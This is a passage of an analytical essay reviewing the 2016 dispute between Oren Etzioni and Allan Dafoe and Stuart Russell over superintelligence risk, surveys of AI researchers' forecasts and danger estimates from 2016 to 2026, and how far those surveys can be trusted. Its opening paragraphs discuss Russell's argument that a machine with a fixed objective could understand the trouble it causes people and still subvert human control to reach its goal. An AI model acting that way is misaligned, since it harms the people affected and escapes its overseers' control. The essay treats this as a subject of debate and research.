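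Etzioni blamed the hard-drive accident on a lack of common sense, which suggests that smarter machines might be safer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had answered Etzioni's survey, similarly thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to reach a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell replies that a machine with a fixed objective, which he calls the "standard model" of AI, could understand the trouble and still have no reason to avoid it. He is right about such machines, but his reply doesn't apply to a machine that uses its understanding of people to work out what they want, and Russell himself thinks researchers must replace the standard model. The risk therefore depends partly on which kind of machine people build, and on whether the better kind works.

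Russell also complains that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent machines would necessarily remain under human control. The lack of an explanation is a good reason to study the problem, but neither it nor the hard-drive example is evidence that people would probably lose control. In an online discussion of Etzioni's 2014 essay, opened by SeekingEternity (2014) in *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter who shared the concern noticed this weakness and complained that his own side told stories about runaway machines instead of offering a rigorous argument about autonomy.

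Another commenter there pointed out that Etzioni had himself worked on AI safety. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld published a paper on making software agents safe, which the commenter called one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety challenges. Although the paper was not about superintelligence, Yampolskiy describes Etzioni as an early leader in AI safety. The paper also makes it harder to argue that such research must wait for more advanced machines.

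### Benefits, reactors and "moonshine"

Etzioni ended his September article by complaining that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called the argument "nonsense". They pointed out that Bostrom expects a magnificent future if people succeed in controlling AI. They compared Etzioni's complaint to telling nuclear engineers not to discuss meltdowns because reactors might provide cheap electricity.

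A stronger version of the complaint is that people would die if warnings about superintelligence delayed safer cars. In his lecture, Etzioni cited more than 30,000 deaths a year on American roads, many of which better technology could prevent, and warned that slowing AI down would be dangerous when other countries were racing ahead. But Dafoe and Russell had asked for work on the risk and had not proposed slowing anything down. Etzioni's examples also come from narrow systems, which he considered very different from superintelligence, so a person could consistently want safer cars and worry about superintelligence.

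Russell later added that the benefits argument is backwards, because an accident can destroy the benefits too. He writes that after Chernobyl, the nuclear industry's annual growth in capacity fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. This comparison is a good defence of people who study accidents, but it is much weaker evidence about AI, because nuclear engineers have real reactors and accidents to study. They can learn from a meltdown and build a better reactor, whereas nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. That makes early work on AI more valuable if the danger is real, but it also makes the danger harder to demonstrate.

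Dafoe and Russell's other nuclear example was a failed prediction. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. This is a good warning to the 20 Fellows who answered "never". But one famous mistake does not show how often experts underestimate progress, and AI researchers had overestimated it when they promised human-level machines within a few decades. Any distrust of eminent scientists' forecasts that the story justifies also applies to the 29 top-cited researchers whose opinions Dafoe and Russell had just cited.

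## What later surveys and events show

When Dafoe criticised Etzioni for not asking about danger, he had already helped to run a survey that did. Dafoe and his co-authors collected the answers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) between 3 May and 28 June 2016, after Etzioni's survey and four months before Dafoe and Russell's reply. Dafoe and Russell quoted no figures from the survey in their reply, and the fuller results came out six weeks later in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

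The team invited all 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. They borrowed the term HLMI from Müller and Bostrom but defined it much more strictly, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" rather than just most professions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061. Assuming HLMI would exist, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, for which the survey's example was human extinction, and a 20% chance to an extremely good one.

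A researcher with these median opinions would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and still seen a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction. Etzioni inferred from distant dates that there was little danger, which rules out this combination. Surveying ordinary authors rather than eminent Fellows probably made little difference to the dates, since neither seniority nor citation counts predicted them.

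Some respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument about machines that pursue badly specified objectives. Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that Katja Grace was his girlfriend, reported their answers. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, and 11% said it was not a real one. But 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 8% thought it more valuable. So most of them agreed with Russell that the problem was real and with Etzioni that it could wait. No other result is as directly relevant to the 2016 exchange, and Dafoe already had the data at the time.

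### Dates and dangers from 2017 to 2023

In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists Müller and Bostrom's HLMI question, using their original definition. The AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065, much later than the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's whole sample. Walsh also questioned readers of a news website, whose median of 2039 was closer to that sample's. This supports Etzioni's suspicion that the earlier respondents were unusually optimistic about progress. However, Walsh did not ask about danger, and he offered a list of dates to choose from, which may have affected the answers.

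*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of conference authors by a team that again included Dafoe. The team defined human-level machine intelligence less strictly, as machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also resurveyed the 2016 respondents. For the 49 people whose answers they could match, the date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

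Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the 2016 questions in 2022 and again in 2023, when they surveyed researchers who had published in six venues instead of two. They report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Survey | Answers (response rate) | 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% |
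| 2017, Walsh | 200 in AI, 101 in robotics (rate not given) | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) | Not asked |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 524 (20%), of which 296 gave usable forecasts | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% |

The forecast dates for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The wider sample does not seem to explain the shift, because authors from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers in 2023 thus expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 did, but did not think it more dangerous. This is some evidence that people judge timing and danger separately, but it is an imperfect test because respondents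 were told to assume that HLMI would exist when answering the question about outcomes.

Opinion did shift towards Russell in one respect. The share of respondents who called his problem "very important" or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 70%. Respondents still did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Etzioni could also fairly cite the 55% who said that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

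### The newest surveys

Grace's team ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, but the latest published figures in the series are still from 2023.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The researchers wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 answers. They did not ask for dates or probabilities. When they asked what one thing worried people most about AI, about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, far fewer than concerned malicious use, misuse and misinformation. Another 4% concerned alignment and control, which overlaps with what worries Russell. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said that the benefits outweigh or match the risks.

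The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction is possible can easily worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% is good evidence against any claim that existential risk preoccupies the profession but, like Etzioni's dates, it cannot show that the other 97% consider the risk negligible.

O'Donovan's team also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, without defining the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Dafoe and Russell had described 75% of Etzioni's Fellows as considering superintelligence inevitable, but Etzioni's survey had not used that word. The share who agreed in O'Donovan's survey was lower, even though artificial general intelligence is a less demanding standard than superintelligence.

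O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni had questioned. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, though they could still have expected another approach to succeed soon.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the source of the disagreement, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell roughly into two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This split resembles the dispute between Etzioni and Russell about autonomy. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Familiarity may cause concern, but people who are already concerned also have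 more reason to learn the concepts.

### How much the surveys can bear

More than four in five of the people invited to the 2023 survey did not answer, and what they think matters a great deal. Of those who answered, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If every person who stayed away would have given less, the share among everyone invited would be only

$$0.15 \times 0.58 \approx 0.09,$$

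or 9%. If they would all have given 5% or more, it would be 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone leaves everything between them open.

The organisers have tried to narrow this range by paying respondents, describing the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and comparing the people who answered with those who did not. In 2016 the two groups differed little in seniority, citations, gender or country of origin, but such comparisons cannot show whether people with similar careers hold different opinions. AI Impacts has a better check, which looks at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the headline figure.

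That check reveals less about sceptics who refuse to take part. At least one prominent sceptic, Tom Dietterich, refused in 2023 after reading the questions, though he had answered Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some made respondents assume that HLMI would be built. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In the FAQ, she guesses that opinions like Dietterich's might explain something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts that the figure is so high. She bases this on a dozen replies to a question about why people had declined, which are too few to support much of an estimate either way.

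The effects of wording are more damaging, at least for the dates. In 2016 the team asked some people when machines would be able to do every task and others when they would be able to do every job. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the combined forecast was 45 years away for tasks and 122 for jobs. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years, with forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. Forecasts were also much earlier when people were given a probability and asked for the year than when they were given a year and asked for the probability. For HLMI in 2023, the two forecasts were 17 and 34 years away, on opposite sides of Etzioni's 25-year line.

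Newer surveys have had trouble with wording too. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement.

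The danger estimates are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts concedes that "extremely bad" may cover outcomes well short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later wave of the panel, uses a more precise question about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. People also handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that researchers do not regard the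 danger as negligible, but it hardly justifies treating 5% as a measurement.

These surveys also cannot settle how many experts think human-level AI will never come, the only real conflict between Etzioni's results and Müller and Bostrom's. To combine the answers, the organisers fit each person's three estimates to a curve that always rises to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strictly false for people who think HLMI might never arrive. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows answered "never", and his question, though crude, recorded that opinion better than the larger surveys do.

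### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace's team largely agrees that the researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and cites research in which subject experts forecast poorly. The team defends the surveys by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses are better informed than most. Grace adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, and that even unreliable guesses can refute a claim about what researchers believe. Grace is right, and a reply to Etzioni's headline only needed to refute a claim of that kind.

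In 2023 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, that was made with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts were still divided in a 2025 survey, in which a quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%.

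The errors run in both directions. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. For 15 of them, researchers in the later surveys expected AI to succeed at a later date than the 2016 group had, which suggests that the earlier group was too optimistic about many practical skills. One-year forecasts look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, but the forecasters were mainly junior AI professionals predicting scores on existing tests, which is much easier than predicting superintelligence decades away.

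### The Fellows' answers ten years on

The shortest timeframe offered in Etzioni's survey, "in the next 10 years", ended in March 2026. None of the 80 Fellows had chosen it, and they were right. Bostrom defines superintelligence as far exceeding the best human ability in general wisdom and social skills as well as in science, and no such machine existed then or at the end of the year.

AI is much closer to superintelligence in mathematics than anyone in the 2016 exchange suggested. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a hard task. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. Inventing such a construction is scientific creativity by any ordinary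 standard.

Evidence from ordinary work supports the opposite conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A machine with these faults lacks the judgement that "general wisdom" implies, even if it can prove theorems.

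The Fellows' success is not very impressive, because rejecting the most extreme option on a list takes little foresight. The 10-to-25-year option is the one that can distinguish between the two sides, and its period runs until March 2041. Six Fellows chose that option, and the other 74 could still turn out to be right.

Etzioni's description of superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" has held up less well, since he drew the horizon at 25 years. In 2023, researchers' date for HLMI, the stage just before superintelligence, was 2047, which was 24 years away and so within that horizon. His statement may still describe majority opinion about superintelligence itself, because the median respondent gave it only a 60% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI.

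AI has advanced further on Etzioni's own measures. His institute had run a contest in which no program scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 the institute announced that its own program, Aristo, had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions from such an exam, excluding those with diagrams. The contest had shown that AI was far from human understanding at the time, but it was a poor guide to how long that would remain true.

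In 2020 Etzioni published a list of warning signs to watch for, which included self-driving cars and AI doctors. This was a better approach than polling Fellows, because anyone can check whether the signs have appeared. Both have appeared in part:

- **Self-driving cars:** Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), and its own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.
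- **AI doctors:** Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had actors play patients in text conversations with a Google system and with primary-care doctors. Specialists rated the system higher on most criteria. A typed conversation with an actor is only a small part of a doctor's job, so this falls well short of a machine that could replace one.

Russell has since gone further than the call for research he and Dafoe made in 2016. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Max Tegmark, Etzioni's opponent in their October 2026 debate, heads that institute. Dafoe co-wrote Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*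 (2025), which treats very capable general AI by 2030 as plausible and sets out safety measures for it.
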